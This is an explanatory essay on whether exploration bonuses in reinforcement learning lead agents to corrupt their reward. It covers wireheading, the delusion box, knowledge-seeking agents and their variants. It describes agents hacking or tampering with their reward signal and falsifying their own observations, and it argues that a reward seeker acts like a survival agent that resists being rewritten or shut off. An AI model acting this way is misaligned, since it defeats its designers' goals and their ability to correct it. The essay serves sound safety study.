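# Do information-gain and curiosity bonuses lead agents to corrupt their own reward?

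## What is a reward-corrupting action, and what does an exploration bonus reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its designers choose the reward so that a high number indicates success at a task they care about. A reward-corrupting action makes the reward the agent observes differ from the reward its designers intended. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it encounters something new, surprising or informative. Designers use such bonuses because an agent that only repeats actions that have earned reward so far may never find better ones.

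There are good practical reasons to use exploration bonuses. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent trained on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. With a bonus for unfamiliar screens, the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. But an agent that tries more unfamiliar actions may also try more that happen to corrupt its reward. How much this matters depends on what the bonus rewards and on what the agent does once it has found a corrupting action.

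### Agents, environments and beliefs

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard vocabulary. The history is the list of all past actions and percepts. A policy maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps each history and action to the probabilities of the next percept.

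Rewards in Leike's setting lie between 0 and 1, but their sum over endless steps may be infinite. The agent therefore multiplies each reward by a discount weight, and the weights for all future steps add up to a finite number. Most work uses geometric discounting, where the weight of a reward t steps ahead is γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy from its current history.

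The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent therefore starts with a class of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν), its initial probability. To predict a percept e it averages over the candidates:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e), summed over all candidates ν.

This average is the Bayes mixture. When e arrives, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), which raises the weights of candidates that gave e a higher probability than the average did and lowers the weights of those that gave it a lower one. The updated weights are the posterior. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under a mixture over all computable environments, with more initial weight on the simpler ones.

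Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, provided the true environment is among the candidates. This guarantee doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, because it receives no evidence about them. Exploration matters because the agent can correctly predict the consequences of what it does and still badly misjudge an alternative that would have yielded more reward.

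### True reward, observed reward and the delusion box

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. To model such cases they start from a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and add one component. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), the number that corresponds to the designers' intent. A corruption function C then determines what the agent receives, its observed reward:

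R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

In the shower, C turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. In a state where the sensor works, C leaves the reward unchanged. The agent's history never includes the true reward, so its policy can depend only on the states, its actions and the observed rewards.

Corruption differs from ordinary noise, which averages out over many readings and which standard learning methods can handle. The shower sensor errs in the same direction every time, so more readings only make the robot more certain of a wrong number. The error can also be large, with the observed reward at its maximum where the true reward is zero.

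Everitt and colleagues apply the formalism to a wide range of cases. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The game was working properly, but its score didn't capture what the designers wanted. In another case, called wireheading, an agent takes over the reward channel itself. The term comes from experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate electrodes in their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates the two, defining reward hacking as the exploitation of any misspecified reward and wireheading as the narrower case where the agent interferes with the measurement. For wireheading, it recommends an architecture that keeps the reward signal out of the agent's control. The distinction helps a designer choose a remedy, but it matters much less for an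 agent that learns only from its history, because the agent receives a high number in both cases. Both count as reward corruption on the broader definition.

An agent might also tamper with more than its reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the "inner environment" (the world proper), and a short program, which goes to the box. The inner environment responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that sets the reward to 1 whatever has happened, or with one that also wipes out the camera image. The inner environment has no access to the program.

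Standing in the shower changes only the reward the robot receives, whereas the box lets an agent rewrite all of its observations. This difference matters for an agent that cares more about observations than about reward. Ring and Orseau devised the box to ask which kinds of agent would use it.

### What a bonus can pay for

Designers have tried many exploration bonuses, most of which reward surprise, information gain or novelty. People use these three terms interchangeably in everyday speech, but their formulas can give completely different bonuses for the same action.

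Surprise measures how improbable the agent thought an observation was before it arrived. If the agent's forecast gave observation o the probability q(o), the surprise is

−log₂ q(o),

measured in bits. The side of a fair coin carries 1 bit and an outcome with a chance of one in sixteen carries 4. The average surprise of a forecast, each outcome weighted by its probability, is the forecast's entropy.

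Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new weights and the old:

information gain = Σ w(ν | e) · log₂ [ w(ν | e) / w(ν) ], summed over all candidates ν,

where w(ν | e) is the weight of ν after percept e. The order of the two sets of weights is deliberate. As *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) explains, KL-divergence measures how well one distribution approximates another, so the formula gives the shortfall of the old beliefs as a stand-in for the new ones. Some authors, among them Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define information gain instead as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. For a single observation the two can differ: the entropy goes up when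 an observation shakes a confident belief, while the KL-divergence is never negative. Their expected values before the observation are the same.

Surprise and information gain can differ. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, each toss carries 1 bit of surprise but no information gain, because the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs. If the agent instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss carries 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of information gain, and later tosses carry neither. Aslanides and colleagues make the same point about the Bayes mixture. Each term w(ν) · ν(e) contains a weight, which expresses the agent's uncertainty, and a probability within the environment, which expresses noise. Surprise depends on both. If every candidate environment is deterministic, there is no noise, and expected surprise equals expected information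 gain. The machine-learning literature, for example *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls the uncertainty that more data can remove "epistemic" and the randomness that remains "aleatoric".

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which some exploration bonuses keep an agent from learning about its environment. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which tells it whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, or it can run the display, which shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. An agent that maximises discounted surprise always chooses the display and never learns the answer, whatever its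 discount factor. An agent with a count-based bonus on what it sees does the same if its score covers 64 steps or more. An agent that maximises discounted information gain inspects the machine. If it instead added up information gain forever without discounting, it would have no preference, because watching endlessly for the alarm is on average as informative as inspecting at the start, and every policy totals 2 bits.

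Novelty, in the sense of a count bonus, involves no beliefs at all. The agent counts how often it has taken action a in state s and receives

β / √N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the count and β a constant that sets the size of the bonus. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the inverse square root to Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an average of N samples is likely to stray from the true mean. That margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimate could still be. Some versions write N + 1 under the root, so that a first visit earns a finite amount.

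Plain counts fail when almost nothing repeats exactly, as with video-game screens. Bellemare and colleagues instead infer a "pseudo-count" from a model that assigns probabilities to screens. Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it assigns after being trained on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If the update raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the screen counts as seen about once. If the update raises it only to 0.0101, the screen counts as seen about 99 times.

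"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" proves that if training on a screen never lowers a model's probability for that screen, the information gain from the screen is at most 1 divided by its pseudo-count. The paper concludes that a bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the pseudo-count leads to at least as much exploration as a bonus for information gain. Using an earlier result by Kolter and Ng, it also argues that a bonus for immediate information gain leads to too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The inequality only sets an upper limit on information gain, so a rarely seen screen can earn a large count bonus even if it teaches the agent nothing.

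Papers define these terms differently. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), for example, defines novelty as the surprise of a state, so a bonus's formula shows what it rewards more reliably than its name does.

### Discovery, adoption and the place of the task reward

An agent discovers a corrupting action when it tries the action and learns what it does. It adopts the action when it then chooses it repeatedly. The robot may step into the shower once while cleaning the bathroom and find its reward at the maximum. It has then discovered the action and lost a few minutes of cleaning. If it stays there, it has adopted the action and the house stays dirty. Arguments about corruption often address only discovery or only adoption. Ring and Orseau grant that their agents do not know at first that their actions have two parts, but assume that each agent has already explored enough to assign the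 existence of a delusion box whatever probability their argument requires. Their conclusions therefore concern adoption and do not establish how likely an agent is to reach the box.

It also matters whether the bonus replaces the task reward or is added to it. The knowledge-seeking agents of universal reinforcement learning, the theory that includes AIXI, have no goal other than knowledge, so they treat reward as just another observation. Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) describes their independence from arbitrary reward signals as an advantage, although what counts as knowledge still depends on the candidate environments and the prior. In a simulated maze that Aslanides and colleagues built, an agent whose only goal was information gain came across the reward-dispensing tile early, moved on, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

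Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, usually adds the bonus to the environment's reward instead. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the common form, r = e + β · i, where e is the environment's reward, i is the bonus and β is a scaling factor. Such an agent still has the usual incentive to raise e, and corrupting a sensor raises e just as succeeding at the task would.

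### Three levers

A multi-armed bandit, the simplest kind of environment, is a small example for comparing agents. In it, an agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, and the outcome depends only on which lever it pulls.

Lever W represents honest work. Its observed and true rewards are both 0.6, and the agent knows the observed reward. Lever T may tamper with the reward, and its true reward is 0. With prior probability 0.1, T overwrites the register that holds the agent's reward, and the agent observes 1 at every pull. Otherwise it observes 0 at every pull. The agent's two hypotheses about T differ only in the number they predict, and neither marks a 1 as corrupt. Lever N produces noise. Each pull shows one of 16 equally likely symbols, and the observed and true rewards are both 0. The agent knows that the symbols are random.

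The first pull of T shows which hypothesis is right. If a 1 appears, the weight of the tampering hypothesis rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. If a 0 appears, the weight of the other hypothesis rises from 0.9 to 1, a gain of log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits. The expected information gain is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. Expected surprise is the same, because the number is certain under each hypothesis. Further pulls of T yield no surprise and no information. Each pull of N carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprise, however many times the agent pulls it, but no information gain.

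| Lever | True reward | Observed reward | Expected surprise per pull (bits) | Expected information gain per pull (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (work) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| T (tampering) | 0 | always 1 (probability 0.1) or always 0 (probability 0.9) | 0.469 at first, then 0 | 0.469 at first, then 0 |
| N (noise) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A count bonus depends on what the agent counts. The bonus here is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already counted that item. If it counts pulls of each lever, the bonus for all three levers starts at 1 and falls to 0.71 at the second pull and 0.1 at the hundredth. If it counts symbols, the bonus for the noise lever falls more slowly. After 160 pulls of that lever, each of its 16 symbols has appeared about ten times, and the next pull still gives a bonus of about 0.30, compared with 0.08 if the agent counted pulls.

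Each pull of T instead of W reduces true reward by 0.6. An agent loses this much when it discovers the lever, and loses it again at every later pull if it adopts the lever.

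## Why would an agent that seeks only knowledge refuse to deceive itself?

Ring and Orseau argued that three of the four kinds of agent they compared would use the delusion box constantly. The exception was an agent that seeks only knowledge, which Laurent Orseau developed the same year. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI depends on rewards from a "teacher" and so is not fully autonomous. He placed his alternative halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter ones more weight. Solomonoff induction only predicts, AIXI acts to collect reward, and the knowledge-seeking agent acts to learn. Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, restated the proposal and added that a definition of general intelligence that needs a teacher is arguably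 incomplete.

Orseau explained the intuition behind the exception in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent can fake a reward by manipulating its surroundings, but it cannot fake knowledge this way because it already knows whatever it would put there. He was not certain, but thought knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

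### One agent with four goals

Ring and Orseau were concerned with shortcuts in general, including shortcuts around rewards for exploring. For example, a designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot would soon find that driving in circles earns the most reward.

Their four agents share one decision rule. Each considers a set of deterministic programs as candidate environments and gives each program a prior weight. For a history h, ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that would have produced it, given the agent's actions. A utility function u(h) scores the history, and a horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the score at step k counts for an agent deciding at step t. The value of a history is then

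v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max over actions a of Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all observations o,

where |h| is the length of the history. In words, the agent adds the weighted score now to the expected value of continuing with the best available action. No computer could carry out this calculation in full. The agents are idealisations, useful for finding out what a goal implies when computing power is no obstacle.

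| Agent | Score u(h) | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | the latest observed reward, from 0 to 1 | every step up to m steps ahead, equally |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step where its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | every step up to m steps ahead, equally |
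| Knowledge seeker | −ρ(h) | only the step exactly m steps ahead |

The knowledge seeker's score is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that are still possible. Before the agent has seen anything, all programs are possible and ρ(h) is 1. Each observation that contradicts some of the programs removes their weight, so ρ(h) falls. An agent that maximizes −ρ(h) is therefore trying to rule out as many wrong environments as it can by a fixed future date.

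### Why reward and goal seekers use the box

A reward seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries the box, it receives 1 per step in the worlds that have one, so its expected reward per step is at least P. If it doesn't, it receives r̄ in the worlds with a box and at most 1 in the worlds without, which gives at most

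P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄).

The box is certainly the better choice once P is larger than this. Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r̄) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.72, the box is worth at least 0.72 per step and honest work at most 0.712. The threshold rises with the average reward from honest work, from 0.5 when the average is 0 to 0.91 when it is 0.9. An agent with a higher average must therefore be more confident that the box exists before it switches, but for any average below 1 there is some probability at which it will switch, and the true reward does not enter the calculation.

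The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, because the derivation assumes that a world without a box might give the maximum reward for honest work at every step. If the agent expects 0.6 from honest work whether or not the world has a box, it switches at P = 0.6. If it can also try the box once and go back to work when nothing happens, it has reason to try it at an even lower probability.

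The goal seeker can start using the box much sooner. Its goal depends only on its observations, so it can program the box to display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Suppose this series takes 3 steps and achieving the goal in the inner environment takes 10. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so real success is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and faked success 2⁻³. By Ring and Orseau's inequality, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The threshold is this low because the agent discounts delay so steeply that it prefers a small chance of success in 3 steps to near-certain success in 10.

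### Why the prediction seeker blinds itself

A prediction seeker has no interest in reward, but the box can also make its observations easy to predict. Ring and Orseau use Hutter's earlier result that a predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q, where ρ(q) is the environment's prior weight. This is because each wrong prediction rules out at least half the weight of the remaining environments. An environment with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore takes about 100 errors to learn. But to use a box, the agent only has to learn that its environment has one, not exactly which environment it is in. All the environments with a box together weigh more than any one of them, so learning this takes fewer errors, about 10 if their combined weight is 2⁻¹⁰.

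Ring and Orseau argue that once more than half the remaining weight lies on environments with a box, the prediction seeker programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. The program has to remove all the real observations, because any that got through could cause errors. The reward seeker, by contrast, can overwrite the reward and leave the camera image intact, so it can still reason and follow what happens around it. Ring and Orseau note that its behaviour invites comparison with human drug use, but they find the goal and prediction seekers closer to the human case, since both cut themselves off from the world.

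An agent that knows its environment can predict it, but accurate prediction doesn't require that knowledge. Orseau warned Muehlhauser against defining knowledge seeking as learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions would then be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a trap, because a constant observation rules nothing out.

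### Why the knowledge seeker looks past the box

In a small example, sixteen possible worlds contain a delusion box and split a prior weight of 0.2 equally, while worlds with no box have the remaining 0.8. Behind the box, each of the sixteen worlds displays a different sequence of four binary digits, one per step.

The agent first programs the box to display a zero where a world without a box would have displayed a one. If the zero appears, it rules out the worlds without a box, and ρ(h) drops from 1 to 0.2. But if the box keeps displaying zeros, ρ(h) stays at 0.2, because all sixteen remaining worlds would produce the same zeros. A more complex program, such as one that displays the digits of π, makes no difference, since all sixteen worlds run it in the same way. If the agent lets the real digits through instead, each one removes half of the remaining worlds, and ρ(h) falls to 0.1, 0.05,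 0.025 and finally 0.0125. A prediction seeker would choose the zeros, because it would expect to guess two of the four real digits wrong.

Ring and Orseau's fourth statement generalises this. No known program that the agent sends to the box can reduce ρ(h) below the combined weight of all environments that contain a box. Observations from the inner environment can reduce it further, towards the weight of the true environment alone. The knowledge seeker gains more by observing the inner environment, so it "will not consistently use the delusion box". "Consistently" allows for experiments like the first zero, from which the agent learns whether there is a box and how it works.

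A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to avoid a program that changes its observations without losing information. If the program turned every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, for example, the agent would learn just as fast. The same applies to a program that overwrites only the reward, provided the agent could learn everything the reward conveyed from the rest of the observation. The agent protects its information about the world, and the reward's accuracy matters to it only as part of that information.

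### How far the argument reaches

Ring and Orseau deliberately call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012) agreed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs.

The fourth statement is also limited to a fully informed agent. This agent knows which environment it is in and can foresee every observation, so it has nothing left to learn. But it still scores its history with the original prior ρ, so it chooses the actions that would rule out the most for an observer who started out ignorant. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Later in the paper they drop these qualifications. They attribute the result to the learning agent in the discussion, and they conclude that a knowledge seeker "will not deceive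 itself by using the delusion box", without the word "consistently".

They justify the step from informed to learning agents by comparison with AIXI, which they expect to converge to its informed counterpart. That comparison is weak, since Orseau reported in a paper the same year that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour. The step is better supported for knowledge seekers, because Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which means that the value of its behaviour approaches the best attainable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that such results for two later versions of the agent cover all deterministic computable environments. The restriction to deterministic environments matters because an agent that can produce random observations, or that is too slow to foresee the output of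 its own program, may be able to surprise itself with the box. These long-run results also do not limit how often the agent uses the box along the way.

The horizon is another weak point in Ring and Orseau's argument, which needs a world with enough to learn that a step wasted now means less knowledge at the horizon. The knowledge seeker cares only about what it will know m steps from now, and that date moves one step later with every step it takes. Suppose that m is 10 and that the four digits are all there is to learn. The agent can spend the present step on the box and still read all four digits in time, and the same is true at the next step. Using the box and looking behind it therefore always have equal value, and the agent chooses between them by a tie-breaking rule, which for Ring and Orseau is alphabetical order. In a world this small, a knowledge seeker could keep putting off its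 investigations and use the box forever.

Something similar happens with the three levers. If we leave out the noise lever, which has no place in a deterministic environment, the knowledge seeker only has to find out what T does, and one pull is enough. W and T are then equally worthless to it, and alphabetical order would break the tie in favour of T. A reward seeker that knows T gives a reward of 1 pulls it for ever because 1 is more than 0.6. Of the three agents, only the prediction seeker has a reason to do honest work from the start, because it already knows what W will show and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing wrong about T.

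Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have already explored, so their argument covers only whether an agent would use the delusion box once it knows about it. They don't address whether a knowledge seeker is more likely than a reward seeker to discover the box, though later work gives some reason to think it is. Orseau et al. show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that a successor of the 2011 agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Such an agent should eventually find out what a delusion box does.

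### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has posed no danger to the agents. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment, where both the environment and the agent can change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. The agent can now lose its code, and with it the ability to pursue its goal.

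For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It learns about its surroundings to avoid danger, but only as far as it expects to be safe. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores the code. Once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

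They then argue that a reward seeker with a delusion box acts just like this survival agent. Their argument covers a special case in which only two programs are possible, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to display 0. The simpleton comes from a related thought experiment, which LessWrong's *simpleton gambit* describes as offering an agent an extremely high reward for making itself unable to act freely afterwards. In the special case, the reward seeker sets its reward to 1 for as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The survival agent is scored in the same way, so the two agents behave identically if they have the same horizon.

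This result changes what adoption means in practice. The robot in the shower loses interest in the housework but otherwise does no harm. If a reward seeker has secured its maximum reward but can still be switched off or rewritten, its only remaining goal is to prevent that. The equivalence strictly holds only for the fully informed agent in the special case, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the limit.

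The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a conflict, because the box hides the dangers they would need to see. A goal seeker might first look for a safe state and then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If the box is too risky, the agent might pursue the real goal instead. The prediction seeker has to gather information to live longer, but every new piece of information may lead it to make prediction errors.

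The knowledge seeker also has to stay intact, since a simpleton learns nothing, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat to make it "somewhat more timorous". But an agent could keep its code safe forever in an empty room without learning anything. To show formally that seeking knowledge differs from seeking survival, Ring and Orseau replace the knowledge seeker with a surprise seeker, which scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. On the assumption that a modified agent receives only predictable zeros, the surprise seeker needs an intact program to be surprised, but an intact program doesn't guarantee surprise. They also give the surprise seeker the survival agent's horizon, which the knowledge seeker does not have. Their conclusion is plausible for the knowledge seeker too, but they prove it only for the surprise seeker.

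### Would a knowledge seeker be any use?

Ring and Orseau suggest that, of the four designs, the knowledge seeker may be the most suitable for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can act intelligently across all kinds of tasks. They argue that the other three agents are interested in an inner value, which they can produce by themselves, whereas the knowledge seeker is interested in every part of its environment.

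Hibbard objected that the knowledge seeker has a very specialised utility function and horizon, while designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in many kinds of agent. The argument about the box still holds, but this objection greatly reduces its practical value. People build agents to clean houses or run businesses, and a knowledge seeker has no reason to do either unless it learns something from the work. Orseau counted independence from a teacher as an advantage, but it also means that nobody can assign the agent a task. If a designer adds a task reward to make the agent useful, the agent again has an incentive to use the box.

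Hibbard's own proposal keeps the task but changes how the agent scores it. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the modelled world. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He cared about their happiness and judged them reasonably happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not have satisfied him, because he would have known it was a film. An agent that judges its success this way gains nothing by feeding itself false observations, as long as its model includes the box.

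The designers must know enough about the environment to specify what the utility function refers to, for instance with a description or photographs of a person, and the agent has to find something in its learned model that matches. Hibbard accepts that this cannot work in every environment, and supports the approach with two worked examples instead of a general proof. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as shooting itself while trying to dry its hair because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. Hibbard also expects that such an agent may still experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works, so his proposal is meant only to keep the agent from adopting the box.

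## Does the argument survive if the agent can produce random observations?

Ring and Orseau's argument assumes that the agent knows what its own program will display. It does if the program displays zeros or the digits of π, but not if the program displays coin flips. The agent then knows only that heads and tails are equally likely, so it can give itself as many unpredictable observations as it likes.

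In the earlier example with sixteen worlds, the four real digits could reduce ρ(h) from 0.2 to 0.0125 at most. If the agent can instead make the box display fair coin flips, each flip halves ρ(h), because every candidate environment gives heads a probability of one half. After four flips ρ(h) is 0.0125, and after ten it is about 0.0002, although all sixteen worlds are still possible. Ring and Orseau's limit on what a program in the box can achieve therefore fails for random programs. Once environments can be random, ρ(h) falls both when the agent rules out a candidate and when every candidate gave the history a low probability.

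Orseau conceded in his interview with Muehlhauser that the original agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, he said, it may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, which "one could well consider" self-delusion. The agent does not need a delusion box to do this, because a detuned television is an ordinary part of the world.

### Three ways to score an observation

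*AIXIjs* compares three knowledge-seeking agents (KSAs) that differ only in how they score a percept e. As before, ξ is the Bayes mixture and w(ν) is the weight of candidate environment ν.

| Agent | Score for percept e | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon-KSA | −log₂ ξ(e) | the entropy of ξ |
| Square-KSA | −ξ(e) | −Σ ξ(e)², summed over all percepts |
| KL-KSA | entropy of the weights before e, minus their entropy after e | Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ), summed over all candidates |

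Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA are entropy-seeking agents, which score highest on percepts they thought improbable. Square-KSA's score always lies between −1 and 0, but Shannon-KSA's has no upper limit, and a one-in-a-million percept scores about 20 bits. KL-KSA is the information-seeking agent, and its score depends on how the percept changes its beliefs.

A short calculation shows how the two goals are related. KL(ν‖ξ) is the sum of ν(e) · log₂[ν(e)/ξ(e)] over all percepts. If we write out ξ as a weighted average of the candidates, its entropy splits into two parts:

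entropy of ξ = Σ w(ν) · (entropy of ν) + Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ).

The first part is the average noise within the candidate environments, and the second is the expected information gain. Shannon-KSA maximises the sum of the two, while KL-KSA maximises only the second. The first part is zero in deterministic environments, which is why the original agent works there.

Now suppose that the agent takes an action with a known random outcome, so that every candidate gives percept e the same probability q(e). Then

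ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · q(e) = q(e),

because the weights add up to 1. The new weight of each candidate is

w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e)/ξ(e) = w(ν) · q(e)/q(e) = w(ν).

The weights stay the same whichever percept arrives, so the information gain is always zero. The entropy of the outcome is still positive unless one percept is certain.

An information seeker may still watch noise that it doesn't yet understand. If it thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90 per cent of the time, it can learn something from each toss about which is true. But its expected total information gain over any number of tosses equals the entropy of its initial weights minus the expected entropy of its final ones, so it can't exceed the initial entropy, here 1 bit. The total surprise from the same coin has no limit. The bound on information gain offers weaker protection when the agent considers infinitely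 many environments, because the initial entropy may then be infinite.

### The agent that ignores noise

Orseau et al. introduced KL-KSA in 2013 for environments that can be random. Their definition covers any countable class of environments, but they focus on the class of all stochastic computable environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They show that the agent does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. They also report that it behaved as expected in various toy experiments.

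Orseau told Muehlhauser that the new agent would probably behave better even in deterministic environments. He thought it would not stay too long with one source of information, and might explore elsewhere before coming back. He said the older agent tends to do the opposite, like a "monomaniac".

With this change, the argument against using the delusion box still holds. If every candidate that contains a box gives the same probabilities for a program's output, the agent learns nothing from that output about which of those candidates is true. This applies to coin flips as well as zeros. Orseau's intuition that an agent cannot fake knowledge is therefore correct if knowledge means a change in beliefs, but not if it means an improbable observation.

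Each pull of lever N gives 4 bits of surprise, compared with 0.469 bits for the first pull of lever T, so Shannon-KSA always pulls N. Square-KSA does too, because N has the highest expected score, at −0.06, compared with −0.82 for the first pull of T and −1 for lever W. Both agents earn a true reward of zero and never learn what T does.

KL-KSA pulls T first because T is the only lever it can learn anything from. It loses 0.6 of true reward and learns whether T tampers with the reward register. With nothing left to learn, it then values every lever at zero. If it breaks ties at random, it earns an average true reward of 0.2 per pull after that. If it breaks them alphabetically, it pulls N forever, as the entropy seekers do, although it would switch to another lever if that lever offered even the slightest chance of learning something.

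The information seeker is certain to discover the tampering lever but has no reason to adopt it. The entropy seekers never discover it, but only because N is noisier. If each pull of N carried less than 0.469 bits, they would pull T once before settling on N. If N were missing and T wrote a new random number into the reward register at every pull, an entropy seeker that discovered this would pull T forever. Unlike a reward seeker, which adopts a corrupting action because it makes the observed reward high, an entropy seeker would adopt one that makes the observed reward unpredictable.

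### Hooked on noise

*AIXIjs* tested the three agents in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. In the experiment "Hooked on noise", one tile next to the starting position emits random percepts from an alphabet so large that each percept is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stopped exploring and watched this tile constantly, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally.

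The thesis describes this environment as adversarial, and the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often such a trap would arise by accident. A second experiment is more informative on that point because nobody deliberately added a noise source. The maze contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The researchers ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and measured how much of the maze it visited.

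In one version, the agent knew the layout of the maze and only had to find the dispenser. After that, the dispenser was the only unpredictable thing left, giving about 0.81 bits of surprise per step. The entropy seekers stayed there, while KL-KSA wandered at random because it had nothing more to learn. In the other version, the agent was also uncertain about the layout and treated each tile separately, so it learned nothing about the other tiles from finding the dispenser.

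| Agent | Share of maze visited, layout known | Share of maze visited, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% (± 20.6) | 98.8% (± 0.93) |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% (± 27.4) | 86.9% (± 7.8) |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% (± 29.6) | 72.7% (± 10.0) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. The difference in the first column is weak evidence of how well the agents explore, since KL-KSA's lead comes at least partly from its random walk. The second column is better evidence, but not all of Shannon-KSA's shortfall is due to noise. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the planning method requires the highest possible score in advance, and that they had to pick an arbitrary number for Shannon-KSA. Square-KSA, whose score is bounded, did considerably better.

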